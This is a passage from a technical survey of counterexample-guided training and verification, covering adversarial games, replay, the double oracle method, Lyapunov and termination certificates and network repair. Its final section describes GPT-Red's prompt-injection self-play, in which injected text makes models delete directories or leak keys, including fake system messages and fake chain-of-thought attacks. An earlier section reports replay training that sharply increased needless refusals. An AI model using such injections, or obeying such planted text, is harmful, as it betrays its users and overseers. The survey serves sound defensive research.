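| 2 | negative | 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 | positive |
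| 3 | positive | 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01 | negative |

The attack shifts every member of a class in the same direction, so the feature still separates the classes, but with the opposite sign. Retraining therefore flips the sign of the feature's weight, and the attacker then reverses the shift.

The weights could in principle settle at zero, but Balcan and colleagues show that they don't if there are enough non-robust features and training penalises large weights strongly enough. Many weak features together can predict the class better than one imperfect robust feature, so the classifier keeps using them and never converges.

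At the equilibrium, neither side has to randomise. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its average, which is usually less than the limit. The feature then averages zero in both classes, so the best weight for it is zero. With that weight, no other shift of the feature would do more damage. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the game has this same classifier, which ignores all the non-robust features.

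Alternating training fails to find this classifier because each retraining treats the latest attack as fixed. For a linear classifier, developers can instead put the formula for the worst attack into the loss, so that training accounts for how the attack changes with the weights. This amounts to a penalty of ε|wᵢ| on each weight. A non-robust feature improves the average score by at most |μᵢ||wᵢ|, which is no more than the penalty, so its weight goes to zero. Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training.

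They compared the two methods on artificial data with one robust feature, which gave the right class 70 per cent of the time, and 2,000 non-robust features like the one in the table. The alternating method reached 100 per cent accuracy on unaltered data and 0 per cent under attack. Optimal adversarial training reached 70 per cent both on unaltered data and under attack.

On handwritten zeros and ones, accuracy under attack after ten rounds of five gradient steps each was about 20 per cent for the alternating method and 80 per cent for the other. With only one step per round, the two methods did about equally well, but a second step lowered the alternating method's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20. The damage therefore comes from fitting the latest attack too closely. Image training of the kind Mądry and colleagues introduced computes new attacks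 for every step, so it is closer to the harmless one-step case. Red teaming followed by a full round of retraining is closer to the harmful case of many steps per round, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

### What a forgetful learner can recover

Jha and Seshia study what a learner can achieve when it can't store everything it has seen. Their finite-memory learner stores only its current candidate, the latest positive example, the latest counterexample and a fixed amount of other information. They compare an ordinary verifier with a restricted one, which returns only counterexamples smaller than the largest positive example so far. Engineers apply the same restriction when they simulate a design only for as long as its longest known correct run.

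According to Theorem 5.3, the restricted oracle makes some problems solvable for a forgetful learner that the unrestricted oracle doesn't, and vice versa.

Lemma 5.4 addresses the harm with an example in which each target permits every number up to some limit. All the forbidden numbers are larger than every positive example, so the restricted oracle never returns anything, while an ordinary verifier returns a counterexample as soon as the learner proposes too high a limit. The example needs a small repair, because the learner could find the limit from the largest positive example alone. Adding a target that permits every number fixes this, provided that the learner can't tell when the positive examples have run out. With the restricted oracle, the learner then can't distinguish a high limit from no limit.

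Some of the targets in Lemma 5.5 are infinite sets of powers of 2, each identified by its smallest member. The others are finite sets that contain at least one number that is three times a power of 2, and may also contain powers of 2. As long as the learner receives only powers of 2, it needs to remember only the smallest.

Suppose it has seen 32, 2 and 8 when 12 arrives. Since 12 is 3 × 4, the target must be one of the finite sets, and the learner now needs the 8 and the 32 that it has forgotten. In a slight variant of Jha and Seshia's procedure, it can recover them like this:

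1. It proposes sets that contain a single number belonging to no target. The oracle returns 31 as a counterexample but not 33, so the largest example so far must have been 32.
2. It proposes each power of 2 up to 32 on its own. The oracle returns 1, 4 and 16, which are wrong. It returns nothing for 2, 8 and 32, so these belong to the target.

With an ordinary verifier, the learner could also test one power of 2 after another, but it couldn't determine where to stop. The restricted oracle's answers depend on the past examples, so they reveal something about those examples. This advantage disappears if the learner has unlimited memory, because it can then store the examples itself. Developers can also keep the memory outside the model, in a file of old attacks, as long as they use it.

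### Replaying old attacks

The simplest use of such a file is replay, which means training on the old attacks along with the new one. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier against four kinds of attack in turn, without replay. The table gives its accuracy under attack in per cent. The last two columns count an image as correct only if the classifier classifies it correctly under every attack introduced so far.

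| Attack just added | Against limited total change, newest attack only | Against warping, newest attack only | Against all known attacks, newest attack only | Against all known attacks, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| limited total change | 69.7 | 2.1 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| warping | 45.5 | 54.5 | 41.1 | 51.3 |
| limited change per pixel | 70.5 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| colour shifts | 66.5 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 36.0 |

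Without replay, the classifier ended up almost as vulnerable to warping as it had been before training against it. Its resistance to the original attack fell, then recovered when the third attack was introduced, presumably because the two attacks are similar.

The replay method in the table tries every known attack on every image and trains on the worst. Its final round took 8.45 hours, compared with 3.11 for training on the newest attack alone, and the time rises with each new attack. A faster version picks one known attack for each batch of images, favouring those that still succeed. It took 2.34 hours and reached 29.4 per cent against all four attacks. Dai and colleagues raised this to 34.9 per cent, in 3.35 hours, by also penalising the network when an attack changed its outputs a lot.

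Language models also forget, even when nobody is attacking them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained a Mistral and a Llama model on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another. Over all six possible task orders combined, the models complied with more harmful requests after this training than before it. The researchers then mixed 500 stored prompts into the 5,000 examples for each task: 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful replies.

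On Mistral, training on those replies left the attack success rate an average of 51.1 percentage points below the original model's and raised refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous by 53.4 points. Replay went far beyond restoring what the model had forgotten, and the 150 harmless prompts didn't prevent the overcorrection. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried training the model to reproduce the original model's output scores on the same prompts. Attack success then fell by only 5.4 points and needless refusals rose by 5.1. This method preserves the old behaviour, including its faults, so it suits developers who were content with the original model.

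Another way to limit forgetting is to retrain from the original weights in every round. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a language model invents jailbreaks, and the researchers retrain the defender this way on all the successful attacks collected so far. Later rounds can't overwrite what the defender learned in earlier ones, but each round has more attacks to train on than the last. The attacker's success rate eventually fell from 73 per cent against the original defender to 7 per cent.

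Fictional scenarios and role-play made up about a quarter of the successful attacks in the first round and under 5 per cent in the second, when neutral technical language and indirect questions largely replaced them. New kinds of failure seem to be appearing, but Wang and colleagues ran only two rounds, too few to show whether role-play would return.

### Responding to the whole record

Replay looks for one model that withstands everything on the list. No such model exists in the game with two attacks, where the best defence is a mixture. Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, finds this mixture by having each side respond to the average of the other side's past moves. The defender blocks whichever attack has been more common so far, and the attacker uses whichever the defender has blocked less often. They still switch back and forth, in longer and longer runs, but each attack's share of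 the total approaches one half.

In any finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages converge to an equilibrium, though the models themselves might not. The latest defender still blocks only one attack, so developers would have to keep the past models and choose among them at random. Convergence can also be slow, because early moves stay in the average long after both sides have found better ones.

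The double oracle method keeps the same kind of record but works out afresh how much weight each item deserves. It comes from McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, who wanted a robot to cross a room while an opponent placed hidden sensors to watch it. The method goes as follows:

1. Start each side with a list of one strategy, such as one path and one sensor position.
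2. Solve the small game in which each side may use only the strategies on its list. This gives the best mixture for each side.
3. For each side, search the full game for the best reply to the other side's mixture.
4. If both replies are already on the lists, stop. Otherwise add the new ones and go back to step 2.

In the game with two attacks, suppose the defender's list starts with "block A" and the attacker's with "A". The attacker's best reply to "block A" is B, so B goes on its list. The attacker now plays B in the solution to the small game, so the defender adds "block B". The next small game is the full game. In its solution, each side chooses between its two options by coin toss, and neither has anything to add.

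The method stops in any finite game because every round except the last adds at least one strategy, and there are only finitely many. When it stops, neither side has a better reply in the full game, so the mixtures are an equilibrium. Developers can also stop early with a known bound on the error. The robot's best reply to the current sensor mixture gives a lower limit on the robot's expected cost at equilibrium in the full game, and the opponent's best reply to the robot's mixture gives an upper limit.

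On a map with 135 by 113 cells and 92 possible sensor positions, the method took 30 rounds and 18 seconds. Solving the whole game directly took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran short of memory. The method spent most of its time finding the robot's best replies. McMahan and colleagues could compute these exactly, and the proof depends on that, so it does not hold if a falsifier searches for the attacker's replies.

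The method can also need a very large number of rounds. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) describes a game in which two players each name a number below some limit. The player with the larger number wins one point, or two if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name the largest number allowed. But the best reply is never more than one above the largest number on the lists, so that largest number rises by at most one per round. With 20-bit numbers and a random start, the method typically needs hundreds of thousands of rounds.

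A tolerance doesn't help there, but it does in another of their games, where one player picks a string of 20 bits and the other tries to guess it. An exact equilibrium uses all of the roughly one million strings, but about 200 rounds are enough to find mixtures that neither player could improve on by more than 0.01 points. Zhang and Sandholm remark that in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds usually produce strong play even in very large games.

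### When there are infinitely many attacks

If pixels can take any value in a range, the attacker has infinitely many strategies, so the argument that the lists must run out no longer applies. In *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020) prove what can still be guaranteed when each side's strategies form a closed and bounded set, the payoff changes continuously with the strategies, and both oracles find exact best replies.

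With any tolerance above zero, the method then stops after finitely many rounds, at mixtures that neither side can improve on by more than the tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, it may run forever, although some sequence of its mixtures approaches an equilibrium. The theorem gives no maximum number of rounds, and the gap between the upper and lower limits can widen from one round to the next, so developers can't predict from a run's progress when it will end.

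Adam and colleagues found in their experiments that the double oracle method converged much faster than fictitious play. They say little is known about fictitious play for continuous games in general. Replay has no comparable guarantee when there are infinitely many attacks, because gradient training isn't a consistent learner.

The assumption that the strategies are bounded is also necessary. If each side can name any whole number and the larger one wins, no equilibrium exists, and both lists can grow forever.

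## Loops that ended with a proof

Researchers in several fields have alternated training and verification until the verifier proved that no failure remained. Many examples come from control engineering, where the specification is a set of inequalities about how a machine moves.

### Certificates that a system settles down

Control engineers want to know whether a machine will return to rest after a disturbance. They can prove that it will with a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state x a number, much like an energy, that is zero at rest, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the machine moves:

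V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every other x in the region

Here 0 is the resting state, f(x) is the velocity of the state at x, and ∇V(x) · f(x) is the rate at which V changes.

For example, let f(x) = −x + x³/4 and try V(x) = |x|, which two ReLU neurons can compute. V then changes at the rate −|x| + |x|³/4, which is negative for every nonzero x between −2 and 2. A verifier would accept V on the region from −1.5 to 1.5. On the region from −3 to 3, it could return the counterexample x = 3, where V increases at a rate of 3.75. No V can work on this larger region, because x = 2 is also an equilibrium, and V cannot decrease there. The loop would run forever or stop without a proof because the region was poorly chosen.

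There is no general method for finding a Lyapunov function. Chang, Roohi and Gao trained neural networks for the purpose in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), with a loss that penalises violations of the three conditions. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, adapt that loss and add a faster verifier. Their V is a ReLU network, so the region divides into pieces on each of which V is linear. The verifier uses this as follows:

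1. It starts in one piece and keeps crossing borders into neighbouring pieces until it has found them all.
2. On each piece, V is lowest at a corner, so computing V at the corners settles whether it is positive.
3. The gradient ∇V is constant on the piece, so only f can make the rate of change complicated. The verifier computes an upper bound on this rate, and splits the piece further where the bound is too loose to decide.
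4. It returns a counterexample from every piece that has one.

The learner keeps all the counterexamples and trains on them along with fresh samples. It minimises an average penalty, so it may still fail on some of the counterexamples it has kept, which means it isn't a consistent learner. The final proof doesn't depend on the learner, because the verifier checks the whole region again in every round.

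The corrections seem to carry over well, judging by the counts of counterexamples. For the Lorenz system, a simplified model of moving air, an early candidate failed in 221 pieces and a late one in only one. For a robot arm with two joints, the count fell from 545 to 1. That last failure was hard to find. Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds, but α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers, took 53 minutes, and the runner-up found nothing in an hour.

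The table compares whole runs with those of Fossil, an earlier tool that also trains certificates and checks them with a solver. The pendulum and the arm each had a neural network controller that the researchers had trained beforehand.

| System | State variables | Neurons in V | Pieces | Hyperlyve (seconds) | Fossil (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 16 | 37 | 11 | 703 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 48 | 10,868 | 43 | over 3,600 |
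| Robot arm | 4 | 42 | 3,010 | 3,194 | over 3,600 |
| Epidemic in 3 places | 3 | 24 | 85 | 7 | 2.6 |
| Epidemic in 7 places | 7 | 24 | 131 | 13 | 642 |
| Epidemic in 10 places | 10 | 24 | 107 | 77 | over 3,600 |

Yarbrough and colleagues don't give the number of rounds. A full check of the arm took a little over two minutes, so the 3,194-second run could have included at most about 25 checks. The times are averages over the runs that produced a certificate, and one in five Fossil runs on the seven-place epidemic failed to produce one.

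One of the two gaps in these proofs is near the resting state. Hyperlyve doesn't check that V decreases within a millionth of that state, so this check alone shows only that the system comes extremely close to rest, not that it gets there. Rival tools leave much wider gaps, about 0.0001 for Fossil and 0.01 for LyZNet. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) presents a method meant to avoid this gap.

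The other gap is that the system can leave the region. One test system follows x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₂′ = −x₂, in a box where both variables run from −10 to 10. At the corner (10, 10), x₁ grows at a rate of 90, so the system leaves the box at once. Showing that a function V falls everywhere inside the box doesn't establish what happens after that. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* closes this gap for systems that move in steps by choosing a level ρ and certifying only the states where V is below ρ. The verifier also checks that the next state is still in the box. Since V falls at each step, the next state is also below ρ, so the system never leaves the box.

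Checking a candidate can also be slow in principle. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that deciding whether a piecewise linear V meets the conditions is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to confirm, but no known method can always prove quickly that none exists. Their test for the rate of change has no guaranteed finishing time, so a loop can get stuck in a single round.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls the pairing of an imprecise learner with a formal verifier unintuitive, but says it "surprisingly works" on many problems. One reason may be that many functions can certify the same system, and the learner needs to find only one of them. If V works, so do 2V and most small variations on V.

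### Proofs that programs halt

A ranking function does for a program what a Lyapunov function does for a machine. It gives each state of a running loop a number that is never negative and falls by at least some fixed amount δ each time round. Such a number can't fall forever, so the loop must stop. Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, use this example:

```
while (x < y || x < z) { x++; }
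```

The loop keeps adding 1 to x until x has reached both y and z. No linear combination of the three variables is a ranking function for it, but a network with two ReLU neurons is:

max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0)

When the loop starts from x = 5, y = −3 and z = 10, this function takes the values 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and then the loop stops.

Giacobbe and colleagues run a program on random inputs, record the values of its variables, and train a network so that its output falls along the recorded runs. The output can't be negative, because the last layer only adds up ReLU neurons with non-negative weights. A solver then checks whether the output falls on every possible pass through the loop. With seven neurons, the method proved that an average of 97.2 of 124 programs halt, with a limit of 60 seconds per program.

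The 124 programs include 14 that the researchers wrote to show where rival tools are weak. On the other 110, their method proved termination for 76.6 per cent, and AProVE, the best of the established tools, did so for 89.1 per cent. Of the researchers' own 14, their method proved 13 and AProVE proved 3. Many of the 14 have loop conditions that involve squares or the word "or", and for such loops a ranking function is much harder to derive than to check.

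This method goes round the loop only once. If the solver rejects the network, the result is "inconclusive" and no retraining follows. The causes of failure that Giacobbe and colleagues describe show how much counterexamples could have helped:

- Some loops behave unusually on only a few inputs, and random runs miss them. A counterexample from the solver would supply the missing case.
- One program needs a ranking function that depends on whether a number is even or odd, which their networks can't express. The problem is unrealisable in that class, so more counterexamples would only confirm the failure.
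- In one loop, the variables i and j are always equal, but the solver doesn't know this. It can reject a correct function because of a state with i = 50 and j = 60, which the program never reaches. This is a false counterexample, and training on it would push the learner away from a right answer.

In a different arrangement, the network is the learner and plays no part in the proof. In *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis*, Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening (2020) trained a network on 29 million random programs to guess a short formula from examples of its inputs and outputs. They used it to find loop invariants, which are conditions that hold on every iteration of a program's loop. A solver checks each guess and turns its counterexamples into new input examples for the network, whose weights stay fixed.

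Adding the counterexamples nearly doubled the number of problems the network solved. The result was comparable to that of an ordinary CEGIS tool, though on a different selection of problems. Polgreen and colleagues note that their loop isn't guaranteed to terminate. When it does terminate, the proof is about the formula, so the solver never has to analyze the network.

### Repairing trained networks

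In repair, the network itself has to meet the specification. Boetius and colleagues repaired four kinds of network, using the same verification software in two modes. One mode searched for the worst violation, and the other stopped at the first violation it found. The table gives the share of cases that ended with a proof.

| Network | Inputs | Weights (approx.) | Cases | Proved with worst violations (%) | Proved with first failures (%) |
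|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 34 | 82.5 | 100 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 65,000 | 50 | 96 | 100 |
| Particle collisions | 6 | 200 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Database index | 1 | 320 | 50 | 92 | 92 |

The aircraft networks score five steering instructions, and the one with the lowest score is given. Under the specification, they must not rank "clear of conflict" as the worst option when the other aircraft is far away and slow. Each digit network had to keep its label for each of 25 training images when no pixel changed by more than 0.03. The collision network had to do the same for groups of ten inputs, and the index networks had to place a database key within one block of its true position.

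On the two larger kinds of network, stopping at the first failure usually took less time than searching for the worst violation, although it often needed more rounds. The search for the worst violation can't stop when it finds a failure, because a worse one may exist. This extra searching usually took longer than the rounds it saved would have, and some runs passed the three-hour limit. On the two smaller kinds, the run times of the two modes rarely differed by more than 30 seconds.

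Running a quick gradient attack before the verifier helped further on the digits, where this combination was the fastest method in 70 per cent of cases. The verifier alone, stopping at first failures, was fastest in 26 per cent. On the aircraft networks, the gradient attack generally found nothing, even though each network had a fault. SpecAttack was about ten times as fast as the verifier there, but it sometimes led to more rounds, and sometimes to a network that took the verifier longer to prove correct. The total running time therefore depends on both the oracle's speed and its choice of counterexamples, which affects the network the learner arrives at.

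The repairs usually did little harm. The median aircraft network gave the same instruction as the original on 99.6 per cent of a large set of inputs, and the digit network kept its accuracy of about 97 per cent. But one aircraft network repaired with SpecAttack agreed with the original on only 14.5 per cent of inputs, even though it was proved to meet its specification. Its scores had moved by just 0.16 on average, so presumably many of them had been nearly tied. The specification covered only one rule about distant aircraft, so the proof did not rule out changes elsewhere.

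The digit proofs are narrow too. Each covers small changes to 25 particular images, and Boetius and colleagues say that specifications this small have no practical relevance. They chose small specifications so they could run many experiments.

### Why the endless runs did not appear

None of these experiments ran endlessly, though this is possible in theory when a verifier stops at the first failure. The failed repairs either ran out of time or got stuck because the learner couldn't remove the listed counterexamples, and none took an unusually large number of rounds. Boetius and colleagues leave open why no endless runs occurred, but their set-up suggests some possible reasons.

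The endless run in the theorem requires the solver to return ever smaller violations in exactly the right order. A real solver returns the first violation it finds and is not designed to return the least useful one each time.

The learner in the experiments also required each listed input to score at least 0.0001, whereas the theorem's learner stops at exactly zero. This small margin guarantees that the loop ends if the weights stay within bounds and the learner meets the margin on every listed input. However, the resulting limit on the number of rounds is far too large to explain why the runs were short.

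Gradient training probably also helps by changing many weights at once, whereas the learner in the theorem makes the smallest correction that works. A training step that removes one failure usually shifts the output on neighbouring inputs too, so the next counterexample is less likely to be nearly identical to the last one.

### Making the end easier to reach

Developers can make a proof easier by building part of the specification into the network. Yarbrough and colleagues subtract V(0) from the output after each round of training, which makes V exactly zero at rest. They also force the borders between the first layer's pieces to pass through the resting state, and found that training then converged faster and more reliably. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses architectures that guarantee a positive V for any weights,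 so the verifier has fewer conditions to check.

A ReLU network with no negative weights is monotone, meaning that raising an input can never lower its output. Over a box of inputs, the output is therefore lowest at the corner where every input is lowest. To prove that the output is always at least 10, a verifier only has to check that corner, however many neurons the network has. A consistent learner also needs at most one correction, because any later failure would imply a failure at the same corner, which the learner has already corrected. But such a network can't represent anything that rises and then falls, such as how comfortable a room is as its temperature increases.

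Limiting a network's sensitivity works for small changes to an image. Suppose that no score can change by more than L times the largest change to any pixel, and that the attacker can change each pixel by up to ε. The right label's score can then fall by at most Lε, and a rival's can rise by at most Lε. The label is therefore safe if its lead on the original image is more than

2Lε

With L = 1 and ε = 0.03, a lead of more than 0.06 proves that no allowed alteration can change the network's classification. Measuring the lead takes one run of the network on the original image, however many pixels the image has. But the developers have to keep sensitivity low throughout the network, which leaves the network less freedom to fit the data.

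The same limit is much less useful over a wide region. With L = 1, inputs that each run from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.05 at every tested point, a grid with ten points per input covers the whole region. That grid has 100,000 points for five inputs and 10⁷⁸⁴ for 784.

Certified training keeps the architecture unchanged and trains the network to reduce a verifier's upper bound on the worst violation. This bound may overestimate the worst violation but, unlike an attack's estimate, never underestimates it, so bringing the bound below zero proves the network correct on the set of inputs it covers.

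A loose bound can lead the learner to make an accurate network less accurate. Take the network max(x, 0) + max(1 − x, 0) for x from 0 to 1, and suppose the specification requires an output of at least 0.5. The output is always exactly 1, so the network meets the specification. The crudest method bounds each neuron separately, between 0 and 1, so its lower bound on the total is 0, which is 0.5 too low. The learner can remove this apparent violation by adding 0.5 to the output, but if the right answer was 1, the network is now wrong everywhere.

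Splitting the range at 0.5 lets the bound prove the original network correct, because one of the neurons is always at least 0.5 on each half. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes a method that does this splitting during training. It keeps a list of boxes that together cover the region, penalises the network wherever the bound fails, and splits any box on which training makes no progress. Tighter bounds hurt ordinary performance less but take more computation.

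In return, certified training makes the network easier to verify. For a flying robot with rotors, simulated in two dimensions, it produced a model that a verifier could check five times as fast as one trained on counterexamples. Training on counterexamples does nothing to keep a network's bounds tight, so a verifier can run out of time even when the network meets the specification. According to the tutorial, it also typically needs a specially designed starting point.

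### What the successes share

All of these proofs rest on a formal specification that a program can check, but having such a specification doesn't guarantee a proof. In *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019) trained networks to keep simulated cars and quadrotors within a fixed distance of a planned path. The networks had fewer than three layers of ten neurons each. When the search found a path that strayed too far, a slower and more reliable controller supplied the right actions for retraining. The loop succeeded in 44 of 50 cases, but success meant that a falsifier had found nothing in a fixed number of attempts, so the 44 controllers came without a proof even though the specification was exact and the networks were tiny.

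Most of the successes also have few inputs. The digit network is an exception, with 784, but each pixel could move only slightly from its value in a given image. Most neurons probably stay either on or off in so small a region, so the verifier has few combinations to check. The aircraft networks have only five inputs, but the specification covers a wide range of each. The number of inputs therefore matters less than how much the network's behaviour varies over the region being verified. In the Hyperlyve runs, for example, V had 107 pieces for the ten-variable epidemic and 10,868 for the three-variable Lorenz system.

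Engineers can sometimes avoid a large number of inputs by dividing the system into parts. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) does this for networks of connected parts. If one central part is linked to many identical outer parts, the verifier checks only the centre and one outer part, and the result applies to the rest. Verifying a hundred outer parts is then no harder than verifying two, but most systems lack the symmetry this requires.

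A small network is easier to verify, but it may have no setting of its weights that meets the specification. The collision network had only about 200 weights and failed in a tenth of the cases, while the digit network had 300 times as many and succeeded in all of its cases when the verifier stopped at first failures. The network's size doesn't affect verification when the verifier checks the network's output instead of the network itself, as Polgreen and colleagues did with loop invariants. A much larger model could therefore replace the network in their loop without making the proof harder.

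The last common feature is a verifier that can settle every case, but a loop can end with a valid proof without one. α,β-CROWN can return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and its proofs are valid as long as "verified" is never wrong, however often the answer is "unknown". When a proof fails, though, developers may not get a counterexample to train on. Even the theorem that Hyperlyve settles every case assumes unlimited time to keep splitting pieces.

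### How large a network can be

The number of neurons is a poor guide to whether a verifier will finish. Yarbrough and colleagues measured how long it took to list all the pieces of several networks. One with 1,064 neurons and two inputs had 280,217 pieces and took 78 seconds. Another with 512 neurons and eight inputs had 6.4 million pieces and took just under 16 minutes. Two rival tools failed to finish either network within an hour. A third network, with 640 neurons and one input, had only 236 pieces.

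For networks with random weights, theory predicts that the number of pieces grows roughly as mᵖ/p!, where m is the number of neurons and p the number of inputs. Doubling the neurons then multiplies the pieces by 4 with two inputs and by 256 with eight, so listing every piece is infeasible for a wide region with hundreds of inputs. A proof also requires the verifier to check the specification on each piece.

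The completed proofs involve smaller networks or smaller regions. The most demanding stability proof, for the robot arm, combined a controller of 256 neurons with a V of 42 neurons and took 53 minutes. The largest repaired network, the digit classifier, had about 65,000 weights, and its proofs covered only the regions around 25 images. Boetius and colleagues call this network tiny compared with modern image classifiers.

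Verifiers that compute bounds without listing pieces can accept much larger models. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor, and its input format can describe a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. But when the epidemic covered seven or more places, α,β-CROWN ran out of time before deciding whether functions of just 24 neurons were correct. Hyperlyve proved each of them correct in little more than three seconds.

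## Red teaming and retraining of language models

No tool can yet verify that a large language model obeys a rule such as "never send the user's private data to a stranger", so developers train models against attackers instead. The largest published example is GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other language models and described in July 2026. According to the paper *GPT-Red*, training it took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

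GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. These can be indirect, hidden in an email, web page or file that the model reads, or direct, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

### How the attacker and the defenders train

GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against each other. One round goes like this:

1. The training system picks a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as one search result.
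2. It gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender delete a directory or post a secret key to a web address.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one final version.
4. Programs and other language models check that the attack follows the rules, for example that it changes only the permitted text. An invalid attack earns nothing.
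5. The defender carries on with its task with the final attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one if it resisted the attack and completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender is the learner here and the attacker is a falsifier. The defender trains only on the final attack of each round, so it gets at most one counterexample per round, even if the attacker found several attacks that worked. The attacker also learns, so the oracle that supplies counterexamples changes as the loop runs. The procedure has no exit test, so it runs until its budget is used up.

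The defender's reward accounts for both kinds of mistake, so a defender that refuses everything gets no reward. Scoring can still go wrong. In one case, an attacker simply asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted this as breaking a ban on Unicode symbols.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red in this self-play against models up to GPT-5.5, then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, the model it wanted to protect, which had not taken part in the self-play. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had generated attacks for training earlier releases. The process therefore has two loops. The inner loop alternates between attacker and defenders within a training run. In the outer loop, each new GPT release is a candidate, and a stronger attacker looks for its failures before the next release.

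### Why attack success rises and falls

OpenAI studied the inner loop in a smaller experiment on the *IH-Challenge* tasks, where an attacker tries to make a model break its higher-priority instructions. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. The attacker started with simple attacks, such as text that claimed to be a new system message, and later found more complex ones, including the fake chain of thought. In this attack, the inserted text imitates the defender's own reasoning, and the defender treats the planted instruction as its own conclusion.

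The attacker's success rate during training is a poor measure of the target model's robustness because it depends on both models. If the rate is 30 per cent in two successive weeks, it could be that neither model has changed or that both have improved equally.

OpenAI therefore also tested the defender on attacks from outside the training run, and its robustness to these attacks rose almost steadily. It compared this defender with two others, each trained against an attacker with fixed weights. Only one of these attackers could try out its attacks before submitting them. Both of the other defenders improved more slowly and ended up less robust, so letting the attacker learn as well as search helped.

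With a fixed attacker and the same number of queries to the defender, revising one attack in response to feedback succeeded more often than making independent attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

### One defender or many

In OpenAI's early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks because it earned the most reward by repeating whatever worked best. If attack A works on the defender 80 per cent of the time and attack B works 20 per cent of the time, the attacker gets the highest reward by always using A, so training makes A more common until the attacker hardly ever tries B.

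With a second defender that has the opposite weaknesses, always using attack A succeeds only 50 per cent of the time on average. An attacker that first tests which defender it faces and then picks the right attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The reward now favours keeping both attacks and learning when to use each.

OpenAI trained an attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights, then tried the attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had found weaknesses particular to each defender. In a related experiment, attackers trained against a defender that didn't learn became good at beating it but did worse against others, and they were more likely to settle on one style of attack.

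A population makes the oracle more varied, but it can reveal only weaknesses that some member has. GPT-Red's opponents were all OpenAI models, and they may share weaknesses that none of its attacks exploited.

### What the tests of GPT-5.6 measured

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against several sets of indirect injections. They differ in how much they have in common with its training.

| Test | Shared with training | Result |
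|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest stored attacks | attacker and types of task | GPT-5.6 resisted between 50 and 89 per cent across this test and the next |
| GPT-Red's stored attacks on new data sets, and on software tasks | attacker | see above |
| New attacks by GPT-Red, in scenarios from a 2025 competition | attacker | under 4 per cent of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks by people in that competition | neither attacker nor scenarios | none succeeded |

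For the first test, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For the second, it held back one data set from each area, such as web browsing, and left out software work altogether. In both tests, the training carried over to attacks and tasks GPT-5.6 hadn't seen. The scores look low partly because OpenAI selected attacks that had already worked, and partly because some cases are ambiguous or wrongly graded, so no model could score 100 per cent.

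In the third test, GPT-Red wrote fresh attacks and could revise them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded. This is closer to what a real attacker would do than replaying a stored set. OpenAI ran the test without the additional safeguards in its products, so the products would probably be harder to break. But GPT-Red had learned its methods on models up to GPT-5.5, so the test doesn't show how well an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself would do. Attackers trained directly against their target beat every defended version of KataGo.

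The human attacks came from outside OpenAI's loop, but they were a weaker test. The competitors wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and couldn't adapt them to it. According to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*, people had succeeded in 13 per cent of the scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red in 84 per cent. The paper acknowledges that people might still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

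In tests of direct injections, resistance improved most against fake chains of thought, from 5.2 per cent of attacks for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 per cent for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 had already had substantial training on which instructions to obey, but this gave it almost no protection against a kind of attack that OpenAI hadn't yet discovered. Once OpenAI knew about the weakness, it was able to correct it.

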